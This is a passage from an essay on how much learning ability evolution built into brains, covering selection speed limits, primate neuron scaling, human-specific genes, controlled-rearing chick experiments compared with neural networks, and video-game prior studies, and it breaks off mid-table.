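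Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a later note. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) states that a species whose pairs have N offspring on average can gain at most log2(N/2) bits per generation. If pairs average four offspring, half survive to replace their parents, and the limit is one bit. He counts information expressed in an animal's traits, not in its DNA. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit for eye color than a species split evenly between blue and brown.

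All of an animal's traits have to share this gain. If the brain received a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations, its design would contain at most 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. (Worden also uses the limit to argue that human ancestors added little new brain design in the last two million years.)

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the less fit half dies. The whole population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G with it.

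Reproduction keeps mixing genes into new combinations, so selection always has a wide spread of fitness to act on, and one death can remove bad versions of thousands of genes at once. In random genomes of 10^8 bits, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of 5,000, and removing the worse half of the population raises the average number of good bits by about 4,000.

Worden calls the model irrelevant to biology because real fitness doesn't add up this way. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. He contrasts the model with a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. Suppose it evolves in ten stages of four bits, with each stage adding 2% to fitness. One animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage those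 animals take roughly 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. His estimate leaves out any time spent waiting for the right mutations.

This is fair criticism of MacKay's assumptions, but it doesn't rescue the one-bit limit as a general law. Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't require fitness to be additive. The information gained per generation is at most

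k × N × C,

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents, and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. The older limits lack the factor N.

Selection gets close to the new bound only when it is weak. Strong selection spreads a favourable variant through the population so fast that most of the selection goes into controlling the path rather than the outcome. Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because their models left out chance. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, selection shifted each of 1,000 sites by only 0.088 bits, too little to matter alone, but the trait those sites controlled gained 88 bits.

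The bound is loose. For a sexually reproducing population of 10,000, with C at 0.03, which Hledík and colleagues consider modest, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. After a million generations, the total could reach 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes, about a tenth of the human genome. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Still, the speed of selection doesn't clearly limit evolved priors more tightly than the amount of functional DNA does.

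### Short descriptions and long searches

The genome's small size doesn't imply that evolution needed little search to find the algorithm, and an example with exact numbers shows why.

Suppose a design is one particular string of 100 bits. The number of trials needed to find it depends on the feedback, even though the description is always 100 bits long. If a tester reports only whether the whole string is right, a blind search may need 2^100 trials. If the tester scores each bit separately, the search needs at most about 100 trials, because it can flip one bit at a time and keep the changes that help. If the tester scores the string in ten blocks of ten bits, each block takes up to 1,024 trials, and the whole string takes up to about 10,000.

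The genome's description length limits what evolution delivered, but how much search that took depends on the feedback available along the way, so even a small genome could have required a lot of search. The feedback can also be less helpful than it looks. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) reports that on some fitness landscapes, evolution can't reach even a local peak in any feasible time, although every step is an improvement.

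Evolution's success shows that, barring extraordinary luck, there is a gradual route to the brain. If Cotra's 10^21 nematodes were replaced every week for 600 million years, about 3 × 10^31 worms have lived, or roughly 2^105. Even if each had tried a new random design, they would have been unlikely to hit a specific target of much more than 105 bits in a single step. People have hundreds of millions of bits of functional DNA, so nearly all of it must have built up in much smaller steps. But the route to the brain ran through fish and early mammals, and it may not be open to someone starting from today's artificial networks.

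Supporters of the rival view can reply that human designers get richer feedback than selection does. Designers can use gradient descent, find out why a design failed, and test one component while holding the others fixed. According to Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the biologist Cynthia Kenyon once remarked that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution couldn't do in a billion years.

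In their genomic-network experiments, Shuvaev and colleagues chose gradient descent over an evolutionary algorithm because it was more efficient, and 500 rounds were enough. The feedback was far better than nature's, since the genomic network was given the trained value of each connection it had to produce.

Even so, finding the compact version took more work than training an ordinary network. For the digits, the search ran for 500 rounds, each using a sixth of the data. That amounted to about 83 full passes through the data, compared with 20 for ordinary training. For the photographs, the search ran for 5,000 passes. Fewer passes might have been enough.

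Engineers lack such good feedback on some parts of the problem. An experiment that shows only whether one learner is better than another yields at most one bit of information. A thousand such experiments yield at most 1,000 bits, enough to specify only a short piece of computer code. Any further information has to come from detailed measurements, theory, gradients or the study of real brains. Engineers should therefore have a large advantage over selection on components they can test quickly and separately, and a smaller one on features that help only in combination or only after a long upbringing.

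### Whether the genome's size was ever the limit

Zador has suggested that the genome's limited capacity may be why people are so smart, because it forced evolution to find general rules instead of detailed instructions. But most human DNA appears to have no function that depends on its sequence, so there was plenty of room for more innate knowledge if it would have helped. The Japanese canopy plant's huge genome also shows that cells can carry far more DNA than human cells do.

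Information in the genome may be harder to maintain than to store. Copying errors damage functional DNA in every generation, and selection has to remove the damage, whereas useless DNA needs no such upkeep. Yudkowsky tried to calculate the resulting limit. Assuming one error per 100 million bases and roughly one bit of selection per generation, he concluded that a mammal could maintain at most 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

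His simulation failed to confirm this, and he added a warning to the post. A reader who rewrote the program found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the error rate, which might allow the entire genome to be meaningful. LessWrong's later summary of the discussion still describes some limit of this kind as probable, but not this derivation of it.

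Hledík and colleagues' calculation helps explain the failure. Under strong selection, the information a population can maintain for a given cost is inversely proportional to the mutation rate, much as Yudkowsky assumed. Weak selection on many freely mixing sites multiplies that amount by roughly the population size. For typical species the result is far larger than the genome, so maintaining information may not have been the binding limit either. Hledík and colleagues caution that maintenance could be harder than their simple cases suggest, because genes interact and neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together.

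The tighter constraint may have been getting information into the genome and from there into the brain. Parents can't pass on what they have learned through their DNA. Genes also act on the brain indirectly, by changing how it grows, so a mutation can more easily make an infant interested in people than make it able to add. Some knowledge also goes out of date before selection can fix it in the genome.

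Some innate instructions are specific. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* gives the example of a connection that reduces heat production when an animal is malnourished. Nothing about proteins makes this connection more likely than countless useless ones, so some DNA must specify it. The whole body has only about 25,000 genes, so the number of such connections must be limited, whatever the unused DNA could hold in theory.

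The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it is much less clear that its size determined how much knowledge evolution built in. Selection could have favoured compact rules in a genome of any size, because a design that leaves most of the DNA free to vary is easier to find by chance and harder for mutations to break.

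## The growth of the human brain from a primate brain

A compact rule for growing a brain may need very little change to grow a larger one. If the human brain is mainly an enlarged ape brain, evolution did most of the search for its design before the human line began. The main evidence for this view is neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of neurons in the brains of humans and other mammals.

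### Counting neurons

Her method, the isotropic fractionator, turns preserved brain tissue into a soup. Detergent breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact, and each cell has one nucleus. Researchers stain the nuclei, count them in small samples under a microscope and scale the count up to the full volume. They use NeuN, a protein that most neurons contain, to find how many of the nuclei came from neurons. In an interview, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (Muehlhauser, 2014), she said that a human-sized brain takes about a month. The older method of slicing the tissue and counting cells in selected slices can take a week or more for a mouse brain.

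In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports that adult male brains weigh about 1.5 kilograms and have 86 billion neurons on average. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thinking. The cortex has a similar share of the neurons in most other mammals she examined.

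How a brain's mass M grows with its number of neurons N depends on the group of animals:

rodents: M ∝ N^1.55; primates: M ∝ N^1.06.

With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain becomes 35 times heavier and a primate brain only 11 times heavier. Rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, but primate neurons stay about the same size. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion.

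Herculano-Houzel fitted the primate rule without human data, so the human brain was a test of it. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, close to the 86 billion she found. The rodent rule predicts only 12 billion for a brain of that mass, and a rodent would need a brain of 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person.

The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four brains, too few to place the male average more precisely than between about 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, but those brains were also lighter, at about 1.3 kilograms. For a brain of that weight, the primate rule predicts 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule predicts 11 billion, so even the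 lower count is much closer to the primate prediction.

Herculano-Houzel had predicted that an elephant would have fewer neurons than a person, which would explain why it is less capable despite its larger brain. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human one but only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number. Herculano-Houzel now regards the number of neurons in the cortex as the main limit on ability. This explanation fits the elephant partly because she revised it after the count.

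Birds pack neurons even more tightly than primates do. According to *Bird brains*, Olkowicz and colleagues found about twice as many neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds as in primate brains of similar size. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as apes on tests of both kinds of skill.

Food may explain why apes never grew brains as large as ours. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons and a gorilla 33 billion. Every billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so 60 billion more would need another 360 kilocalories. She doubts that apes could get this extra energy from raw food, and proposes that cooking removed the limit. If she is right, energy limited the size of ape brains, and evolution didn't have to find a new design to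 produce the human brain.

### Seven million years of growth

The earliest hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, had brains of about 350 millilitres some seven million years ago, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the brain of *Australopithecus* at 450 millilitres about three million years ago, similar to a great ape's, and the brains of modern humans and Neanderthals at 1,350 to 1,500. Our species' brains averaged 1,499 millilitres at their peak in the late Paleolithic and have shrunk since.

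Herculano-Houzel used the primate scaling rule to estimate neuron counts from fossil skull sizes. The estimates are 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals.

Researchers disagree about whether this growth was steady. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls and separated the changes within each species from the differences between species. They ran every model 1,000 times with different family trees, dates, body weights and species labels, since all of these are uncertain. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species, and faster in later species. The appearance of new species didn't explain the increase.

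*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that long periods without growth interrupted the trend toward larger brains. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes an 80% jump in brain size with the arrival of *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million years ago. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change before each.

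Even Gingerich's shorter phase lasted about 20,000 generations. None of these accounts requires a single mutation that turned an ape's brain into a human one. Brain volume increased from 450 to 1,350 millilitres over three million years, an average of less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation. Growth this slow suggests that selection could favour slightly larger brains at many points, and this kind of feedback shortens a search.

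### Genes found only in humans

Some of the mutations behind this growth may be identifiable. People have several genes that other living apes lack, most of them partial copies of older genes.

ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago from a partial duplication of the gene ARHGAP11A. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* explains that a later change to a single DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. Experimenters have since added the gene to several animals:

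- In mouse embryos, it increased the number of progenitor cells, whose divisions produce neurons. The normally smooth mouse cortex folded in half of the cases, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.
- In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that neurons formed over a longer period and that the upper layers of the cortex gained more of them.
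- In marmosets, a small monkey, the gene ran at roughly its natural level, and the cortex of the fetuses became larger and folded.
- Mice with a similarly natural level kept a larger cortex as adults and also showed better cognitive abilities, as *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports.

The NOTCH2NL genes also keep progenitors multiplying for longer before they turn into neurons. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* describes experiments in which extra NOTCH2NL prolonged this multiplication in mouse embryos and in organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells. Removing the genes made cells mature sooner and produced fewer neurons. In people, deletions of these genes accompany unusually small heads, and duplications unusually large ones. More NOTCH2NL isn't always better, though, because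 *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* finds that later evolution reduced the amount of protein the genes produce.

SRGAP2C, a gene about 2.4 million years old, affects the connections between neurons. It blocks the older gene SRGAP2A, which limits the number of synapses and speeds their maturation. *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) reports that neurons then form more synapses and the synapses take longer to mature, both typical of human neurons. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that monkeys carrying SRGAP2C also developed different connections in the cortex.

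Adding a human-specific gene to an animal shows what the gene can do, but doesn't show that it caused the human brain to grow. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* argues that these genes may not have been essential. A macaque has 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex and a chimpanzee about 8 billion, and that nearly fivefold increase happened without any human-specific gene. The chimpanzee's number then only had to double to reach the human one, which in principle would take a single extra round of division in every progenitor cell.

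This criticism supports the scaling view, because if earlier primates had repeatedly evolved larger brains by other means, the developmental program was already easy to extend.

### How much selection could have added

The number of generations since the split from chimpanzees gives a rough estimate of how much information selection has added. Six and a half million years is about 260,000 generations of 25 years. At one bit per generation, the total is 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, which is equivalent to 15 pages of text. The date of the split makes little difference, since the 7.43 million years used in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* raises the total only to 37 kilobytes.

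The rate makes a very large difference.

| Bits per generation | Where the rate comes from | Total over 260,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Worden's example of a new sense organ | 1 kilobyte |
| 0.29 | Kimura's estimate | 9 kilobytes |
| 1 | Worden's limit when each pair has four offspring | 32 kilobytes |
| 600 | Hledík and colleagues' limit for a population of 10,000, with modest variation in fitness | 20 megabytes |

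The highest total is a quarter of the functional DNA in the genome, so theory alone can't establish that the human line added little. But populations probably stayed far below that limit. All four totals also cover the rest of the body. If the brain's share were a quarter of a bit per generation, it would total about 8 kilobytes.

By Kimura's measure, a new variant that spreads through a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of each gene, adds about 14 bits. Even 32 kilobytes would therefore cover some 18,000 such variants. The duplication that created ARHGAP11B and the later change to one of its letters would together use only 29 bits.

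The computation involved was also a small part of evolution's total. Suppose that 100,000 hominins were alive at any time and that all of them had modern brains running at 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 6.5 million years, or 2 × 10^14 seconds, they would have performed

10^5 × 10^15 × (2 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

This is one five-millionth of the evolution anchor of 10^41, but still 40 million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

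### Where the costly search may lie

The evidence suggests that most of evolution's search happened before the human lineage began. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. It reached that size in about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems, probably through changes to a small part of the genome. If so, humans share most of the priors behind efficient learning with other primates, or with mammals in general.

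The weakest step in the inference is from neuron count to ability. Herculano-Houzel notes that a person has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla probably has about three times as many as a baboon, yet only the step from gorilla to human led to algebra. She suggests that neurons gain power in combination, so that tripling a large brain does more than tripling a small one, and that there may be thresholds. Both ideas are possible, but cell counts can't test them.

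The effects of SRGAP2C suggest that the brain's organization changed as well as its size. Counting neurons by grinding up the tissue would miss most such changes, because it destroys the connections. Herculano-Houzel accepts that some regions can expand more than others while each still follows the primate rule relating its mass to its number of neurons.

The best-known candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which contributes to planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by Brodmann that put it at nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of a chimpanzee's. Gabi and colleagues later counted its neurons and found no relative increase in humans, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Even if the share of neurons is the same, they could be connected differently in humans.

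Some rewiring follows automatically from growth. Across primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections rises roughly as N^0.84, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. Doubling N therefore multiplies the number with long-range connections by only about 1.8, and a larger share of the wiring becomes local. According to *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012), it is hard to separate such by-products of size from specializations for language or for understanding other minds.

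The abilities of *Homo floresiensis* are harder to explain by brain size alone. It lived between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and apparently made sophisticated tools with a brain of only 430 millilitres. It may have kept useful changes in brain organization that its ancestors acquired when their brains were larger. The human line therefore probably added more than neurons, though evolution could still have found the additions with little search. Slower maturation, for instance, may be a small genetic change with widespread effects.

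Even if evolution needed little search to get from a primate brain to a human one, it may have needed a great deal to find the scalable primate layout. Most mammals with large brains never evolved a way to add cortical neurons without making each one larger. The primate ability to support a brain that uses a lot of energy is also old. *Humans Don't Use As Much Brainpower As We Like to Think* (Neuroscience News) reports that ring-tailed lemurs and pygmy marmosets use about as large a share of their energy on their brains as people do.

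Evidence from birds makes it less likely that the layout was a lucky accident. Their ancestors separated from those of mammals more than 300 million years ago, yet parrots and songbirds also evolved dense brains. *NSF Workshop Report* notes that parts of the bird forebrain contain columns that process information much as the cortex does, although the forebrain as a whole is arranged differently. Some of this similarity may come from the common ancestor, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

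Machines may also not need dense packing, which let many neurons fit into a skull that an animal could carry. Computers have no such size limit. Artificial networks need more data than people do to learn, and size alone doesn't close that gap, so they probably lack something other than the ability to grow, perhaps something that monkeys and mice already have.

Much of the difference between people and apes may come from what people learn from one another. Neanderthals had roughly as many neurons as we do, and human brains have become smaller since the late Paleolithic even though human knowledge has grown enormously. Püschel and colleagues note that accelerating brain growth fits a feedback loop in which larger brains support culture, technology or language, and these in turn favour even larger brains.

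If culture explains most of the gap, the genetic step could have been smaller than the difference in ability suggests. Selection may mainly have added a readiness for language and an interest in copying others. But apes raised and taught by people don't acquire language as children do, so culture can't replace whatever the human genome added. Culture also affects what counts as efficient learning, since a pupil who masters algebra in a year benefits from centuries of work on how to explain it.

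### What an AI builder would still have to find

If the inference holds, a builder who had a system that learned as well as a monkey or an ape could expect to reach human ability mostly by enlarging it. The builder would still have to create that first system, which is the larger part of the work, and how much work it takes would remain in dispute. People also use the inference to argue about how suddenly AI could overtake humans.

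If the inference fails, enlarging such a system would produce a very capable ape. The builder would also have to find the human changes to wiring, timing and motivation, and might need to raise a system for years to test some of them. Suppose the builder needed 260,000 bits and each bit took one complete upbringing at 10^24 FLOP. The search would cost

(2.6 × 10^5) × 10^24 = 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP,

or about 500 times the computation used for Grok 4. Noisy results would raise the cost, and cheaper tests would lower it. At 20 megabytes, the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP, still about 600 million times less than the evolution anchor.

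## Newborn chicks raised in controlled environments

If humans share most of their useful priors with other animals, newborn animals are a good place to look for them. In a 2019 paper, Zador argued that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. Many animals function well within about 12 days of birth, and some within 28 hours. Mice defend themselves against looming shapes that could be birds of prey, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine.

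The fostered deer mice are his most striking example, because closely related species dig burrows with tunnels of very different length and complexity. Fostering rules out the possibility that the mice copy these differences from their parents, but other kinds of experience could still contribute.

Zador also explains why selection should favour innate behaviour. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and it breeds sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, as it can when the environment changes within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

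Zador accepts that people are an outlier, since they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. An animal's early competence is also not necessarily innate, because a good enough learner could pick up a great deal in a day or two. Distinguishing innate knowledge from fast learning requires control over everything the animal sees.

### One object from many angles

Chickens are among the few animals that allow such control, because chicks can explore on their own soon after hatching. Young primates, rodents and pigeons need a parent, and watching the parent move could teach them how an object's appearance changes as it turns.

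*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes the method, called controlled rearing. The eggs incubate in darkness, and an experimenter with night-vision goggles moves each hatchling to its own 66-centimetre-long chamber. Screens on two of the walls show the only objects the chick sees. The food is loose grain because grain doesn't keep a fixed shape as a solid object does. A camera in the ceiling records the chick's position nine times a second, day and night.

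Imprinting lets experimenters test the chicks without training them. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to an object it sees early on, normally its mother, and tries to stay near it. The period for forming this attachment soon ends, so experimenters can then run more than a hundred trials with little effect on what the chick has learned.

In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013), the psychologist Justin Wood raised 35 chicks, each with a single virtual object. For the first week, the object rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, each chick had a 20-minute test every hour, with its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour on the other. The chick's own object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle the chick was used to,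 so on most trials it matched the images from the first week more closely, pixel by pixel, than the chick's own object did.

The chicks still tended to choose their own object. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed 23 of the birds. All of them had imprinted, and on average they spent 88% of their time beside their object when the other screen was blank. In the harder test, 87% of the birds recognized the object across new views.

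Chicks recognized objects less well when they were raised with poorer visual input. Wood and Wood showed ten chicks three images of an object, 15 degrees apart and changing once a second, whereas the 2013 animation had 72 images. These chicks preferred their own object on 59% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with line drawings failed the recognition test, while chicks raised with solid versions of the same objects passed. The chick's visual system learns fast, but only from input that looks and moves somewhat like real objects.

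Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains have powerful built-in mechanisms for recognizing objects from any angle, which would be a fairly rich evolved prior.

### Networks trained in the same chambers

Wood's group later tested this conclusion on artificial networks. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a replica of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded images from a camera moving through it. They trained each network without labels on these images, which showed one object from one range of viewpoints. Then they froze the network and trained a simple classifier, using only the network's output, to distinguish the two test objects. They tested the classifier on viewpoints it hadn't trained on.

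Convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, depending on the learning algorithm, where chance was 50%. The convolutional prior helped considerably, since a 34-layer network with random connections and no training scored 76.1%. But training made a large difference to smaller networks, raising a ten-layer network from 60.1% to 88.9% and a four-layer network from 52.5% to 77.2%.

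The four-layer network was trained to respond more similarly to views less than about a third of a second apart, and less similarly to other views. An object seldom turns into something else that quickly, so the network learns which changes in appearance to ignore. Pandey and colleagues applied the same rule to transformers, which lack convolution's built-in assumptions about space, and the transformers matched or outperformed the chicks. Nearly all the networks that learned from the timing of views also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

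Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, concluded that his 2013 claim needed revision. They now think the newborn brain has a general ability to learn from how views change over time, and that this is enough to explain what the chicks did.

However, the networks had help from a classifier trained on labelled pictures of both test objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. When the classifier was trained on only one range, its scores fell but stayed above chance. Most of the networks that learned from time also passed a version of the test that used no labels.

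The networks did not clearly need less visual data than the chicks either. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, assuming it sees ten a second and sleeps half the time. The networks trained on at most 80,000 images but went through them 100 times, for a total of up to 8 million viewings.

The researchers also helped in a less obvious way by programming the camera to keep the object in view while crossing the chamber, then to stop and turn in each direction. A live chick has to choose where to look, and its attachment to the object keeps it nearby.

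Pak and colleagues had already tested simulated agents that chose their own movements. They rewarded 312 agents for finding novel input and gave each a million steps in the virtual chamber. Only 37% imprinted, and 5% recognized the object from new viewpoints. Another 21% consistently preferred the wrong object, which looked more like the view they had seen. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* describes a similar failure at separating an object from its background, which every chick could do but no artificial agent could.

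These agents had very simple visual networks, which may explain part of the gap. A reward for novelty also tends to pull an agent away from a familiar object, while imprinting draws a chick back to it. If that is the main difference, the agents lacked an innate motive and might not have needed innate knowledge of objects.

*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) extended the work to objects the networks had never seen. Untrained transformers grouped these objects by colour, but they grouped them by shape after training on 80,000 simulated views of a single object whose two faces differed in shape and colour. Training did not produce grouping by shape when the researchers restricted where the simulated animal could look or move. The study also found that the human retina alters images in ways that help with learning shape, and that these alterations can replace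 the artificial blurring and cropping engineers often use in training.

In a 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood argued that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general-purpose network is coupled to a specialized body. If so, some of what evolution supplied may be in an animal's eyes and the way it moves. An engineer could copy much of that by measuring animals, without repeating evolution's search.

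### An expectation that experience did not change

One result from the same laboratory, on object permanence (the expectation that things continue to exist when out of sight), fits less easily with general learning. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, first raised eight chicks for four days with a virtual object that was never hidden. When the object then moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time beside that screen during the next minute. Seven also succeeded on a harder test, in which a screen slid over the object and carried it back to one side.

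Another eight chicks saw the object disappear and return thousands of times. For four of them, it always came back from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. These four could have learned to wait where it would reappear, but they all went to the screen where it had vanished, as did the four chicks raised with normal events. Thousands of counterexamples didn't reverse the chicks' expectation that the object would be where it had vanished, though with so few birds, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of experience.

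The genome's contribution in this case is uncertain. Wood and colleagues suggest that learning may begin in the egg. Before hatching, waves of activity cross the retina along connected paths, much as the image of a moving object would, and synapses could learn from them. A critical period might then fix what the synapses learned. The genome would need to specify only the source of the waves, a learning rule and some timing, which could take far fewer bits than a description of how objects behave.

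In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, Steven Byrnes suggests that a brainstem circuit may instead keep track of where something worth approaching was last seen. Such a circuit would not learn from experience, so counterexamples wouldn't affect it. Returning to where the object vanished was enough to produce the result with the teleporting object, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

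Some experiences can weaken the expectation. Wood and colleagues report that chicks that see objects jump about in plain view develop impaired object permanence. The expectation may also be one of several built-in structures. Lab Manager's *Study proves vision and touch are linked at birth* reports that chicks can connect touch with sight without any earlier visual experience.

### Attraction to faces and animals

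Innate preferences make a chick less likely to imprint on an unsuitable object, such as a bucket. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, found that chicks with no visual experience preferred a stuffed hen to a control object, and a stuffed chick to one with its parts scrambled. Vallortigara and others have also found that chicks are attracted to biological motion, which they tested with points of light that move like the joints of a walking animal.

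The innate cue for a face seems to be just three dark patches, two for the eyes above one for the mouth. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that human newborns look preferentially at this pattern within minutes of birth, and perhaps even in the womb. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face prefer it too. The animal evidence matters because most studies of human newborns tested babies who had already been able to see for several hours. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) addressed this by testing newly hatched chicks as well as babies.

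A cue this crude needs little room in the genome. A template of ten by ten squares, each light or dark, would take 100 bits, plus the bits needed to connect the detector to the animal's movements.

Experience then adds detail to innate face processing. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months and still preferred faces, whether monkey or human. After they had seen only one kind, their preference shifted towards it. *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision* reports that chicks raised with a single virtual human face learned to tell it from most others. Zador suggests that people similarly have innate circuitry for processing faces but learn whose face is whose.

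### The kind of prior, and whether people share it

The evidence best supports the view that simple innate cues and motives direct a fairly general learner towards useful experience, and that at least one expectation, about hidden objects, is hard for experience to overturn. The results of all the chick experiments can be explained without assuming that the genome stores a lot of visual knowledge.

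This weakens the inference from early competence to innate behaviour, since a week of looking at one object is enough for a general network to learn to recognize it. It doesn't weaken the evidence from deer mice, whose burrows are hard to explain by anything they saw. Zador may well be right about most of what most animals do, but his claim may still explain little about how people learn so efficiently.

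This mixture of a general learner with innate cues and motives should make evolved priors somewhat easier to replace. Engineers already had the general learner, since transformers designed for other purposes could do the task. The cues and motives appear short enough to write down, but finding the right ones is a separate problem. In the successful simulations, people who knew what the network was meant to learn had decided where the camera should look.

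How far this applies to the human cortex is less clear. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process sight with homologous circuits, inherited from a common ancestor. These circuits form clusters in birds and layers in mammals, but both groups have orderly maps of the visual field and cells that respond to particular orientations and directions of movement. *Filial Imprinting*, a 2026 review, leaves open whether the similarities between imprinting and social bonding in primates come from shared ancestry or convergent evolution.

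Chicks need working vision much sooner than babies do, because they have to follow their mother soon after hatching. They may therefore have evolved more innate visual abilities. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants don't search for hidden objects until eight or nine months old. Later experiments with easier tests found that infants have some expectation that hidden objects still exist within the first few months, but by then they have seen many things disappear and come back. Testing whether they need that experience would mean raising a baby in a controlled chamber, which would be unethical.

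The attraction to faces is the finding in chicks that most safely extends to people, because newborn babies show it too. *Face detection mechanisms* suggests that this attraction depends on circuits below the cortex. The cortex could then start as a general learner while older parts of the brain influence what it learns about, which is close to Byrnes's theory. But rats and pigeons, like chicks, can recognize objects from new angles, so success on this task can't show whether a human cortex needs further priors to learn language or algebra.

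## Video games with human assumptions removed

Experimenters can take away some of what adults rely on when they learn something new. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with a simple platform game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player steers a figure along platforms and up ladders, avoiding spikes and a pink monster, to fetch a key and then reach a door. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

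The researchers changed how the game looked or responded but kept its underlying structure, reward and shortest route to the door the same. They recruited a separate group of 120 people online to play each version.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
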